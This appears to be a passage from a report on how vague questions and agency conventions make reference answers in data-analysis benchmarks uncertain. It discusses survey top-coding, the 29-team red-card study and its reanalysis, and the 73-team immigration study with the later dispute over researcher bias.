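The age adjustment mainly gives less weight to the oldest group and more to the youngest. Moving one adult in a hundred from the oldest group to the youngest would lower the obesity rate by about 0.03 points and the hypertension rate by almost 0.5. The crude and adjusted rates for severe obesity would match even without LongDA's one-point minimum.

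Excluding pregnant women makes little difference either, as GPT-5's answers suggested. Suppose pregnant women are 1% of adults and the rate among everyone else is 40.3%. If every pregnant woman had a BMI of 30 or more, including them would raise the overall rate to 40.9%. If none did, it would fall to 39.9%. Both figures are well within the 5% tolerance, which runs from 38.3% to 42.3%.

The stated threshold does not fully explain this agreement, because the hypertension figures also have a stated threshold and still differ between crude and adjusted rates. A benchmark writer would have to calculate the reasonable alternatives to know whether the answer to a question depends on such choices.

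### When the public file gives a different answer

A correct analysis can also miss the published figure because agencies alter public files to protect respondents' identities. One common method, top-coding, replaces every value above a limit with the limit itself. In the NHANES codebook that Li and colleagues reproduce in GPT-5's log, everyone aged 80 or over has a recorded age of 80, although their average age is 85. If this group made up 5% of adults, the average adult age calculated from the public file would be a quarter of a year too low. Top-coding would not change the share of adults over 60, but it would make the share over 85 impossible to calculate. Similarly, top-coding very high incomes would lower average income but not change the poverty rate.

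Withheld variables can also prevent an outside analyst from matching an official figure exactly. The public file gives no pregnancy status after age 44, so an outside analyst could not exclude a pregnant woman of 46 from the obesity figures, as an agency analyst could. Few women are pregnant at that age, so the effect on the obesity rate should be tiny.

Public files often reproduce simple official rates. The Congressional Research Service used the public CPS file to count 34.5 million poor people out of 338.1 million in 2025, or 10.2%, which matches the published official rate. Detailed tables for small groups are more likely to differ from the published figures, because removing or altering a few records can change them noticeably.

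Agencies also revise their data. The Census Bureau first published an official poverty rate of 10.6% for 2024, then changed it to 10.7% after updating the population totals used for the survey weights. The supplemental rate for 2024 also changed, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics found errors in the code for its thresholds. *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) reports that the corrected thresholds raised the 2024 rate from 12.9% to 13.0% and lowered the rates for earlier years by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

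Early health insurance figures carry a similar risk. Cohen and Briones (2026), in *Health Insurance Coverage*, warn that NHIS estimates from preliminary files typically differ from the final ones by up to half a percentage point. For a rate of about 8%, a half-point difference would fail a plain 5% relative tolerance but pass LongDA's rule.

Sometimes the published figure is wrong. CDC's tables for 2024 contain two figures for the share of adults aged 18 to 64 without insurance, 11.6% and 10.8%. The second is almost certainly an error, because the same table gives rates of 11.1% for employed people, 28.0% for unemployed people and 11.8% for people outside the workforce, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. If a benchmark writer copied the 10.8%, a plain 5% tolerance would accept answers only up to 11.3% and reject the correct 11.6%. An analyst who had only the data file couldn't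 detect this reference fault.

### How much is left to the analyst

Most of the large gaps in these cases come from the choice of estimand, and agency conventions determine much of that choice. CDC's definition sets the blood pressure threshold, a government directive sets the official poverty measure, and the Census Bureau defines "uninsured" for the CPS.

Most of the remaining choices have small effects. The treatment of people whose time without insurance is unknown changes the estimate by at most 0.6 points, and including pregnant women changes the obesity rate by at most about the same amount. The exception is age adjustment, which changes the hypertension rate by 3.2 points even though CDC and its statistics center define hypertension the same way. These cases are too few to give a rate for all descriptive questions, but benchmark writers could probably prevent many disputes by adding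 a few words.

However, some conventions are stronger than others. A government directive backs the official poverty rate. For insurance, WDEF's *About 8% of the country lacked health insurance in 2025* reports that many researchers regard the Census Bureau as "the official scorekeeper". But the bureau runs both the CPS and the American Community Survey, and its figures for the 2024 uninsured rate include 8.0%, 8.2% and 8.5%, so analysts who agree on the agency must still choose a figure.

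## Twenty-nine teams and the red-card question

When a question about poverty or health insurance is vague, an analyst can fall back on an agency's definition, but most academic research questions have no such definition. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. Critics of the study argued that the teams may not have been estimating the same quantity, a problem that affects descriptive questions as well as hypothesis tests like this one.

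### The data and the teams

A sports statistics company supplied records on 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season. The records go back to each player's first professional match. Each of the 146,028 rows covers one player and one referee, and gives the number of matches in which they met and the number of cards the referee showed the player. Two people who did not know the research question rated skin tone from photographs, which were available for 1,586 players. The final scale runs from 0 (very light) to 1 (very dark).

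The file also lists each player's position, height, weight, age, club and league. Nobody told the teams which of these to use. The club and league were the player's current ones, even for red cards from years earlier, when he may have played elsewhere.

The teams had 61 analysts, 38 of them with doctorates. Each team first worked alone, then commented on other teams' methods without seeing their results, and could then revise its own analysis. After that, the teams discussed all the results, and some changed their models again. Silberzahn and colleagues expected the comments to make the analyses more similar, if they had any effect.

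### Odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93

The study reports each team's result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If *p*₁ is the probability that a very dark-skinned player gets a red card in a match, and *p*₀ is the probability for a very light-skinned player, then

odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

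An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Players get a red card in only about 4 of every 1,000 matches, and for such rare events the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two probabilities. The table shows what the teams' results would mean if very light-skinned players got exactly 4 red cards per 1,000 matches.

| Result | Odds ratio | Red cards per 1,000 matches, very dark-skinned players |
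|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.89 | 3.6 |
| Median | 1.31 | 5.2 |
| Highest | 2.93 | 11.6 |

Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. No team found a significant negative one.

The full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was for most teams. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, are far above the next one, 1.71, and both are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 2.93 runs from 0.11 to 78.66, so it is compatible with almost any answer. The middle half of the estimates lies between 1.21 and 1.39, an interquartile range (IQR) of 0.18. Even this difference is not trivial, since it is the difference between about 21% and 39% more red cards.

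### Expertise, beliefs and peer ratings

Silberzahn and colleagues examined whether the analysts' expertise explained the variation in their estimates. They divided the teams into two groups by qualifications, teaching experience and publications on methods. The more expert group had a median odds ratio of 1.39 and the other group 1.30, but the estimates varied by about the same amount in both groups.

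Team leaders' prior beliefs explained little of the variation in estimates either. Before seeing the data, the leaders rated how likely it was that referees favour light-skinned players. These ratings correlated at only 0.14 with the teams' final estimates, which could easily be chance with 29 teams. By the time the teams submitted their final reports, the correlation between the leaders' beliefs and the estimates had risen to 0.43. The leaders seem to have adjusted their beliefs to their results more than the other way round.

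The analysts also rated one another's methods. Teams with higher ratings in the first review had a median estimate of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest. In a later review by analysts who knew the technique, confidence in a method was almost uncorrelated with the size of its estimate.

That correlation can show whether well-rated teams got higher or lower estimates, but not whether they agreed more with each other. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, found that they did agree more. They treat a team's confidence score as a stand-in for expertise. The standard deviation of the odds ratios was 0.01 among teams with the top score of 5 and 0.51 among teams with a score of 3 or less.

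This striking pattern has two weaknesses. First, one team, with an upper limit of 78.66, accounts for much of the variation in the low-scoring group. That team must be in the group, because no other combination of teams could produce the spread of upper limits that Kummerfeld and Jones report for it. Second, the top score of 5 suggests that the scores come from the later review, which used that scale. Everyone already knew the results by then, so some reviewers may have lost confidence in a method because its result looked odd.

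### Four readings of the question

In 2021, the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl offered a different explanation. They argued that results varied so much mainly because the question was unclear. From the teams' reports, they identified at least four readings of it:

1. **A raw difference.** Do dark-skinned players get more red cards, for whatever reason? This is a descriptive question, and answering it requires no control variables beyond the number of matches.
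2. **Discrimination.** Do referees treat a dark-skinned player differently from a light-skinned player who is otherwise comparable and behaves in the same way?
3. **Prediction.** Which variables best explain who gets red cards, and is skin tone one of them?
4. **Exploration.** What new or unexpected results can an unusual method produce? Some teams seem to have chosen this approach because they knew that many others were running standard analyses.

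The teams' emails support at least the first two. Kummerfeld and Jones quote one team that assumed the question was whether players get more red cards solely because of their skin. Another used no controls and argued that for a descriptive statement "it does not matter why a player ends up getting more red cards". A third thought most of the variables should probably be included but added that "we can't be sure given the way the question was framed". Silberzahn and colleagues, by contrast, had described the question as clear.

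### Why a control variable changes the question

Auspurg and Brüderl write the first two readings as equations. For the raw difference, the equation is

Yᵢ = α + βXᵢ + εᵢ

where Yᵢ is whether the player got a red card in match *i*, Xᵢ is his skin tone, α is a constant and εᵢ is whatever skin tone leaves unexplained. The answer to the question is β. For discrimination, the equation is

Yᵢ = α′ + β′Xᵢ + γWᵢ + δZᵢ + ε′ᵢ

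W and Z are control variables, and the answer is β′. β compares dark-skinned players with light-skinned players without controls, while β′ compares those who have the same values of W and Z. If the controls are related to both skin tone and red cards, β and β′ will usually differ, and both can be correct.

Position is a good example. Suppose defenders get 6 red cards per 1,000 matches and forwards get 2, whatever their skin tone. Suppose dark-skinned players play 60% of their matches in defence and the rest as forwards, while light-skinned players play 40% in defence. Dark-skinned players will then get 4.4 red cards per 1,000 matches and light-skinned players 3.6, an odds ratio of about 1.22. Within each position, the ratio is 1. An analyst could correctly report either 1.22, which is the raw difference, or 1, which shows that the referees in this example do not discriminate.

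In this example, position is a *mediator*, a variable through which one thing affects another. Auspurg and Brüderl recommend controlling for mediators that would lead to more red cards even under equal treatment, such as position or build. A *confounder* (W in the equation) influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. It is hard to think of anything that influences both a footballer's skin tone and his red cards, but age creates a similar problem. Growing numbers of dark-skinned players have entered these leagues in recent years, so they tend to differ in age from light-skinned players, and age may affect how often a player is sent off.

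Some controls make the estimate worse. A *collider* is a variable that two other variables influence, and holding it constant can create a link between them that does not otherwise exist. Six of the 29 teams controlled for goals scored. Goals are partly a result of red cards, because a player who gets a red card misses the rest of the match and at least the next one, so he has less time to score.

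Suppose clubs hire dark-skinned players only if they are better scorers, so each would score 10 goals in a full season and each light-skinned player would score 9. Half of each group gets a red card and loses one goal as a result. Referees treat the two groups identically. But among players who finish with 9 goals, every dark-skinned player has had a red card and no light-skinned player has. An analyst who compares players with equal goals would wrongly find extreme discrimination by referees. In the real data, red cards are too rare to change many goal totals, so the distortion is probably much smaller.

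Position is a safer control than goals, but it could also be a collider. Auspurg and Brüderl note that a player's competitive temperament, which the file does not measure, could influence both his position and his red cards.

### 486 specifications of one reading

To find out how much results would vary under a single reading of the question, Auspurg and Brüderl chose discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis, which tests every combination of a stated set of defensible choices. Age, height and weight could each be left out or included as a straight line or a curve. Position could be left out or divided into 5 or 12 categories. The model could include the player's club, the country of his league or neither, and it could include or omit his share of victories. These options give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 specifications.

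| | 29 teams | 486 specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Median odds ratio | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Statistically significant | 69% | 68% |

All 486 estimated odds ratios were above 1, and they clustered around 1.2 and 1.3. Of the analytic choices, controlling for club had the most influence, lowering the odds ratio by 0.12 on average. Auspurg and Brüderl conclude that social research can give consistent answers when it starts from a precise question.

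The estimates are much closer in size, but they differ as much as before in whether they are statistically significant. About a third of the specifications gave no significant effect, almost exactly the same share as among the original teams.

Auspurg and Brüderl also warn that a consistent result can be wrong. The file does not include minutes played or how often each player commits fouls. They calculated that a missing variable correlated at 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make the effect insignificant. They think such variables probably exist, and that better data would show no racial bias in red cards. So they do not regard the figure their models agree on as the true effect of discrimination.

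### How much of the spread came from the wording?

The most direct test would have been to sort the teams by how they read the question and compare the variation within and between the groups. Auspurg and Brüderl considered this but rejected it because most teams never stated which question they were answering. They mention in a footnote that the ten teams they were certain had studied discrimination had a median of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.10. This is evidence for their explanation, but teams that state their purpose clearly may also be more careful in other ways. There are no matching figures for the other three readings.

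The drop in the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.06 exaggerates the effect of a clearer question. Removing only the two highest estimates lowers it to 0.18, cutting the variance by about 85%. The question's wording is unlikely to have caused those two estimates. The team that found 2.93 used one control variable and a model designed for counts. Two other teams used broadly the same approach and found 1.40 and 1.41. The second-highest estimate, 2.88, comes from a coefficient of 0.28 that Silberzahn and colleagues converted into an odds ratio by treating it as a correlation. A correlation that strong would be surprising for an event as rare as a red card, so the conversion may have inflated the estimate.

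Auspurg and Brüderl would probably attribute such results to the fourth reading, exploration. But a team can try an unusual method however precise the question is. Auspurg and Brüderl also blame inexperienced analysts and the lack of strict peer review. Strict reviewers might well have rejected the strangest models, but inexperience is a weaker explanation, because only 6 of the 61 analysts had neither a master's degree nor a doctorate.

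The multiverse is evidence against part of their argument. Some of the 486 specifications have no controls, and Auspurg and Brüderl acknowledge that these estimate the raw difference, which is the first reading of the question. Yet those estimates fall within the same narrow distribution as the rest. So in these data, moving from the raw difference to discrimination hardly changes the answer, and confusion between the two readings cannot explain most of the original spread. The remaining spread must come largely from controls that Auspurg and Brüderl ruled out, such as goals, or from the teams' statistical methods.

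Auspurg and Brüderl vary the method little in their main results. All 486 specifications use logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and treat repeated matches by the same player in the same way, whereas the teams' methods ranged from simple correlations to Bayesian clustering. Auspurg and Brüderl cite a separate reanalysis by Young and Stewart, who allowed many more forms of model and got a similar distribution. That makes the narrow range more convincing, though in both cases a few people decided which models were reasonable. In a later article, summarized in Quantitative Social Research's *New Publication*, Auspurg and Brüderl count it as a strength of many-analyst studies that one or a few authors no longer make that decision.

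They showed that one reading of the question can give stable estimates, but not that differences in reading were the main reason the teams' estimates varied.

### Replies

The original organisers do not seem to have published a formal response. Brian Nosek, one of the four, announced the reanalysis on Twitter as a critique of "interpretations" of their paper, according to posts collected by Altmetric. Later in 2021, he, Silberzahn and Uhlmann co-wrote *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021), which still emphasizes that different and perhaps equally justifiable choices can lead to different results.

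Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, agree that analyses with different estimands cannot measure uncertainty about one answer. But they argue that if a many-analyst study is meant to record how researchers work, the mixture of estimands is one of its findings. Researchers often start with vague questions and choose an estimand without noticing. On this view, Auspurg and Brüderl explained part of the variation without showing that it is harmless, because a reader of a single published study would still not know which quantity the study estimated.

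A better question can also leave more open than its writers expect. Kowall and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, asked several groups of epidemiologists whether marital status influences the incidence of cardiovascular disease. The organisers fixed the marital groups and the diseases in advance, but analyses of people at a single point in time suggested that never-married people were at lower risk, while analyses that followed people over the years suggested that they were at higher risk. One possible reason is that never-married men are more likely to die after a heart attack or stroke, and a survey at one point in time misses those who have died.

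Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, note that at least one group did not read the question as causal, despite the word "influence". Rohrer et al. were surprised that the choice of control variables made little difference. The red-card multiverse gave a similar result, apart from the effect of club. An undefined estimand can therefore matter a great deal in one dataset and very little in another, and the question's wording alone does not show which.

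It is still uncertain whether precise estimands would greatly reduce disagreement in general. Breznau and Rinke, who helped run a larger many-analyst study on immigration, wrote in *Reply to Engzell* (2023) that there was not yet enough evidence to know.

### The red-card question as a benchmark item

If a benchmark used the original question with the median of 1.31 as its reference answer, a plain 5% tolerance would accept estimates from about 1.24 to 1.38, which covers only 8 of the 29 teams. LongDA's rule, with its minimum tolerance of 1, would accept 27 of them, including the estimate of 0.89, which is in the opposite direction. Neither rule separates good analyses from bad ones, because the question does not define the quantity to be estimated.

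The raw difference would be easy to specify as the odds ratio of a red card per match between the two ends of the skin-tone scale, with no control variables and a stated rule for combining the two raters' scores. Competent analysts should then get almost the same number.

An analyst who has named discrimination as the estimand must still decide which variables are mediators and which are colliders, a choice they cannot make from the data alone. Even among Auspurg and Brüderl's 486 specifications, a 5% tolerance around the median of 1.28 would reject estimates of 1.2, many of which come from models that control for club.

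The analysts in the original study disagreed about whether that control was acceptable. Ten teams had included club or league in their models. Silberzahn and colleagues asked them to rerun the analysis without these variables but let them choose which version to submit. Daniel Molden, a co-author, objected strongly. He argued that 150 to 200 players per league move each year, so using a player's current club to explain red cards from his whole career was a major mistake, not a defensible choice. If he was right, some of the variation the study attributed to analysts' discretion was due to error.

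## Seventy-three teams and the effect of immigration on support for welfare

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams, with 161 researchers in total, to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. They collected 1,261 models, compared with the 29 that the co-author who objected to the club variable could look through. The data came from an opinion survey, so they are closer than the football records to the material of a survey-analysis benchmark, although the teams were still testing a hypothesis rather than answering a descriptive query.

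### The survey and the task

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) asks people in many countries the same questions about politics and the economy. In one set of six questions, respondents say whether it should be the government's responsibility to reduce income differences between rich and poor, and to provide a job for everyone who wants one, health care for the sick, a decent standard of living for the old, the same for the unemployed, and decent housing for those who can't afford it. They answer on a four-point scale from "definitely should be" to "definitely should not be".

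The organisers supplied these answers for 31 countries and up to five survey years between 1985 and 2016. They added two measures of immigration for each country. The *stock* is immigrants as a percentage of the population, and the *flow* is the net change in the stock.

Every team began by reproducing part of a well-known study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had found no effect of immigration. The organisers used this stage for a separate experiment on reproduction. Each team then designed the test of the hypothesis it considered best and submitted a plan before running it. Teams could use any of the data and add other data about the countries. The organisers promised authorship to everyone who finished, whatever their result, so that nobody had a reason to look for a striking result.

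The participants were well qualified. Breznau and colleagues report that 83% had taught data analysis and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method.

### 1,253 estimates and 89 conclusions

One team decided after preliminary checks that the data could not test the hypothesis, and another team's models produced no usable numbers. The other 71 teams contributed 1,253 estimates. Most teams submitted at least 12, because they analyzed each of the six questions once with the stock and once with the flow.

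A quarter of the estimates were statistically significant and negative, the direction the hypothesis predicts. Another 16.9% were significant and positive, and a little over half did not differ significantly from zero. The teams also had to state a conclusion, and 16 of them gave separate ones for stock and flow, which made 89 conclusions in total.

| Conclusion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The data support the hypothesis | 23 | 25.8% |
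| The data reject the hypothesis | 54 | 60.7% |
| The data cannot test the hypothesis | 12 | 13.5% |

"Reject" is a less definite answer than it sounds. Breznau and colleagues let each team decide what counted as support or rejection, and teams generally chose "reject" when their results were inconclusive or consistent with no effect. Another analyst might call the same results inconclusive. The share of a team's tests that backed its conclusion accounted for only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so teams with similar results often interpreted them differently. If a benchmark question required a verdict on the hypothesis, analysts would disagree about how to interpret the estimate as well as about the estimate itself.

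### Which choices change the question

No two of the 1,261 models were identical. Some of the differences concern the estimand, while others concern only the estimator, the method for calculating the estimand from the data.

| Choice | Options | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One of the six questions, or a combined score | Estimand |
| Form of the answers | Position on the scale, or simply for or against | Estimand |
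| Immigration | Stock or flow | Estimand |
| Countries and years | All of them, or a selection | Estimand |
| Comparison | Between countries, or within a country over time | Estimand |
| Grouping of respondents | Multilevel model, or adjusted standard errors | Mainly the estimator |
| Fitting method | Least squares, maximum likelihood or Bayesian | Estimator |

Immigration could easily reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for health care, so a team that analyses one question and a team that combines all six may get different results and both be right. The same is true of teams that measure the stock of immigrants and teams that measure the flow. A country with many long-settled immigrants and few new arrivals has a high stock and a low flow, and people may react more to a change in the number of immigrants than to the number itself.

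Selecting countries and years changes which population the answer applies to. The selection would matter only for precision if the effect were the same everywhere, but few researchers would expect immigration to have the same effect on support for welfare in Norway in 1996 and Hungary in 2016.

The multilevel structure is mostly a technical matter. Everyone surveyed in a country in the same year shares one immigration figure, so 31 countries and five survey years give at most 155 figures, however many people answer. A multilevel model takes this grouping into account. An analyst who treats every respondent as independent evidence about immigration will get a standard error that is far too small and may report a significant effect where there is none. Ignoring the grouping would be an error, but analysts can reasonably choose between a multilevel model and another sound correction.

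In *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), George Borjas, an economist, and Nate Breznau, one of the organisers, report how common some of these choices are. Of the models, 50% use stock and 47% use flow. About 16% use a combined score for the six questions, 34% use all available countries and 64% include the 2016 survey.

Some of these choices would also arise in a descriptive query. Borjas and Breznau report that in 2006 an average of 80.3% of respondents across the programs thought the government should be responsible for them. That figure includes both "definitely should be" and "probably should be" answers. A query about "support for social programs" would have to specify which answers count as support, which programs to average over, and which countries to include.

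### What "95% unexplained" means

To find out which choices produced the spread, Breznau and colleagues read all 1,261 models and recorded 166 "decisions". These were features of a model, such as its outcome or its countries, and features of the team, such as its software and its members' prior beliefs. The researchers set aside 59 decisions that only one or two teams had made, because a variable like that would mostly identify the team, and kept the other 107.

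They then used regression to predict the estimates from the decisions. In outline, the equation for model *i* from team *j* is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + Σₖ βₖdₖᵢⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the estimated effect of immigration, and dₖᵢⱼ records whether the model involved decision *k*. The term uⱼ is what one team's estimates share that the recorded decisions don't explain, and eᵢⱼ is the remainder. The unexplained share is the combined variance of u and e, divided by their combined variance when the same equation is fitted without the decisions.

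Breznau and colleagues could not include all 107 decisions in the equation because there were only 71 teams. They added the decisions in groups, starting with the survey question and the measure of immigration, and kept those that improved the prediction enough to justify the extra complexity. Their preferred version has 18 variables. Research design explains 2.6% of the variance in the estimates and the researchers' characteristics explain at most 1.2%, while 95.2% remains unexplained. For differences between teams, the unexplained share is lower, at 82.4%. A similar analysis of the teams' conclusions leaves 80.1% unexplained.

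The 95% figure measures how poorly one equation, with a short list of recorded decisions, predicts the estimates. It does not mean that that much of the variation is random or beyond explanation, because each estimate follows completely from the data and the team's code. Anyone who reruns the code should get the same number.

The equation will do badly if the effect of one choice depends on another. Suppose four models give these invented estimates:

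| | Without the 2016 survey | With the 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | −1 | +1 |
| Flow | +1 | −1 |

The average estimate is zero for both the stock and flow measures of immigration, with or without the 2016 data. An equation that adds separate effects for the two choices explains none of the variance, even though the two choices together predict every estimate exactly.

Breznau and colleagues looked for such interactions after reviewers asked about them. They had 2,637 usable pairs of decisions but could include no more than seven pairs at a time, so they drew random sets of seven and fitted over a million equations. None of the pairs they found explained more than their preferred equation. The search could not find combinations of three or more choices, which may provide most of the explanation. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*,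 cite a later simulation based on the same experiment. In that simulation, no single choice explained much, but higher-order interactions explained a large part of the meaningful variation.

In the original article, Breznau and colleagues also simulated 2,304 models and found that 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance in the results. They use this figure as a benchmark, and the share explained among the real teams was well below it. But a program makes every choice in such a simulation, so hidden habits or accidents can't account for the 84% left unexplained. A large unexplained share among real teams is therefore weak evidence that such things affected their results.

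The figure also doesn't show that the unexplained variation was legitimate. The organisers checked every team's code and could not reproduce some of the results, either because of coding mistakes or because the code did not match the model the team had intended. Those teams then corrected their work. This kind of check finds results that don't follow from the code, but it can miss a mistake in code that runs without errors. For example, a script that reads the four-point scale backwards reverses the sign of every effect and gives the same wrong answer each time.

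The method also makes it almost certain that unusual mistakes will count as unexplained variance. An error that only one team makes is either missing from the list of decisions or among the 59 that Breznau and colleagues set aside. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme estimates can account for much of it, as two did in the red-card study. Unusual but sound choices also count as unexplained variance. To separate them from the mistakes, someone would have to read the code behind the extreme estimates and judge each choice.

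### Did the teams' views affect their estimates?

Before the teams saw the data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The 2022 analysis found no significant association between the answers and the results. Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the same 1,253 estimates and concluded that the two were associated.

A team counted as pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6 on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed). Of the remaining teams, those with at least one member who chose 1 or 2 counted as anti-immigration, and the rest as moderate. There were 31 pro-immigration teams, 31 moderate teams and only 9 anti-immigration teams. The anti-immigration teams supplied 134 of the estimates.

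The average estimates line up with the teams' views: 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. A positive number means that immigration increases support for social programs. Borjas and Breznau then fitted the equation

AMEᵣₛ = αIᵣ + controls + error

AMEᵣₛ is the average marginal effect estimated by model *s* of team *r*, and Iᵣ is the team's view of immigration. The controls are the team's size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and members' disciplines. Weighting keeps teams with many models from dominating the result. Adding these controls increases the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams from 0.033 to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.02 to 0.15, so the gap could be small or very large.

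Borjas and Breznau attribute the conflict with the 2022 result to the choice of controls. The earlier equation included both the teams' views and the features of their models. But if views affect the estimates through the models that researchers choose, those features are mediators, like a footballer's position in the red-card example, and controlling for them removes the effect one is looking for. This is a good argument for leaving out the model features, but it does not establish which other controls to include.

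To show how views might influence results, they examined five choices: whether to combine the survey questions, whether to use stock or flow, whether to model country-years as groups, whether to use all countries, and which survey years to include. These choices occurred in 58 combinations, and for each one they averaged all the estimates that used it. The combinations chosen by pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.058 on this average, which is 68% of the 0.085 gap. With a different measure of the teams' views, the share is 54%.

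These percentages probably overstate the role of the five choices. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. For those combinations, the "expected" estimate is the average of the same teams' results, so it also reflects everything else the teams did, including any mistakes.

The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. Breznau and colleagues had described the effects in standard deviations, whereas Borjas and Breznau describe them as changes in the probability of support for each extra percentage point of immigrants. If so, a tenth of the estimates imply that one extra point lowers support by at least 7.1 points. If the effect were linear, raising the immigrant share from 10% to 20% would then lower support by at least 71 points, which is hard to believe. Either many of the models behind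 these extreme estimates are badly wrong or the estimates are not in those units.

### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl, who had reanalysed the red-card data, also examined this result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026). They reproduced the published numbers but found that these depended on how Borjas and Breznau had coded the teams' disciplines. According to their comment, that coding effectively removed 80 estimates by four teams, whose results contradicted the hypothesis of bias.

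The four teams were still in the data file, but they no longer influenced the estimated effect of views on immigration. Suppose only one team has a lead author from communication studies, and the equation includes a separate constant for that discipline. The constant will fit that team's average exactly. The team's result then cannot change the estimate, because the category has no other team to compare it with. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that the four teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they went back to the outcome measure and weights of the 2022 article.

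They also question why the equation controls for discipline. The supplement by Borjas and Breznau shows that the gap is 0.05 without controls (standard error 0.03, not significant) and 0.10 with discipline as the only control (standard error 0.04). The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes the comment's argument that a link which appears only after adding a control is often a sign of a badly specified model, unless there is a theoretical reason for the control.

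Borjas and Breznau say they control for discipline because different disciplines teach different methods and may attract people with different politics. These differences could hide a real link between researchers' views on immigration and their estimates. If sociologists favoured immigration more than other researchers but used methods that gave lower estimates, the two tendencies would cancel out in the raw averages. According to the comment, though, Borjas and Breznau never explain why discipline should hide the link in this case.

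Both sides ran many versions of the analysis:

| | Borjas and Breznau | Auspurg and Brüderl |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 883 | 84 |
| Versions with a significant effect of views | 88.2% | 3 (3.6%) |

Borjas and Breznau count an effect as significant at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%, and their 883 versions cover several outcomes, including the chance of an extreme estimate. But the contrast probably arises mainly because each side chose which versions to run. Borjas and Breznau varied the specifications in their own article. The blog post quotes Auspurg and Brüderl as saying that 81 of their versions avoid the choices they object to, and that the three significant ones are the published specification and two close variants.

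In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error "simply false". They say the comment offers no new evidence that would require a correction, and that they had already acknowledged the small sample and the limits of secondary data. One result in their supplement, based on a simpler coding, also supports them. When a team's background is measured only by the lead author's discipline, the gap is 0.068, with a standard error of 0.028.

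How much four teams can change the result matters more than whether "coding error" is the right term. If the finding depends on whether 4 of 71 teams are counted, it is too fragile to establish that the teams' views influenced their estimates. But the comment does not establish that those views had no influence. The blog post suggests that the study may have shown no detectable bias, but a moderate bias could easily go undetected with nine anti-immigration teams.

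It is also unclear which result a supporter of immigration would want. Borjas and Breznau treat greater support for social programs as a sign of social cohesion, and so good news about immigration. A reader pointed out in a comment under the blog post that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for these programs. The researchers' expectations, which the organisers measured separately, did not predict the estimates. Borjas and Breznau found almost no correlation (−0.08) between whether researchers believed the hypothesis and whether they wanted tougher or looser immigration laws.

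### Choices that are permitted but unreliable

The average of the 1,253 estimates is 0.001, which would be useless as a reference answer under either marking rule from the earlier sections. A plain 5% tolerance would accept only answers between 0.00095 and 0.00105. LongDA's minimum tolerance of 1 would accept anything from −0.999 to 1.001, which includes large effects in both directions.

A benchmark could instead accept any answer that follows from permitted choices. The dispute over bias points to a weakness in this approach, even though the evidence for bias is fragile. Suppose a question leaves the measure of immigration open, and the estimated effect is −0.03 with the stock of immigrants and +0.03 with the flow. Two analysts run both versions, and each reports the one that suits their politics. The benchmark would accept both answers, because both measures are defensible and both calculations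 are correct. But a reader who sees only one answer wouldn't know that the analyst chose it for political reasons or that the other measure reverses the sign.

If analysts picked between the two measures at random, the average of many reports would be close to the average of the two results. But if preference guides the choice, like-minded analysts will all err in the same direction. Asking more of them won't reduce the error, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

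Marking one answer at a time cannot reveal this. An advance plan helps but is not a complete safeguard, because a researcher who knows the literature may already know which measure tends to give which result. Breznau and colleagues required plans but let teams change them. Peer review of methods is not a clear guide either. Reviewers who saw descriptions of the models but not the results gave moderate teams the highest average score (0.35 standard deviations above the mean), followed by anti-immigration teams (0.03) and pro-immigration teams (−0.33). Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that reviewers may have preferred conventional models, which are not necessarily closer to the truth.

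A benchmark can do more by asking for the result under each permitted choice. In the example, an analyst would report both −0.03 and +0.03, and a program could check each number against its reference. Requiring every result would also make it harder to report only a preferred one, which Borjas and Breznau expect AI to encourage by making it easy to search many specifications. This works only for choices the benchmark's writers anticipated, and the experiment recorded 59 decisions that were each made by only one or two teams.

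## Two experiments that tightened the instructions

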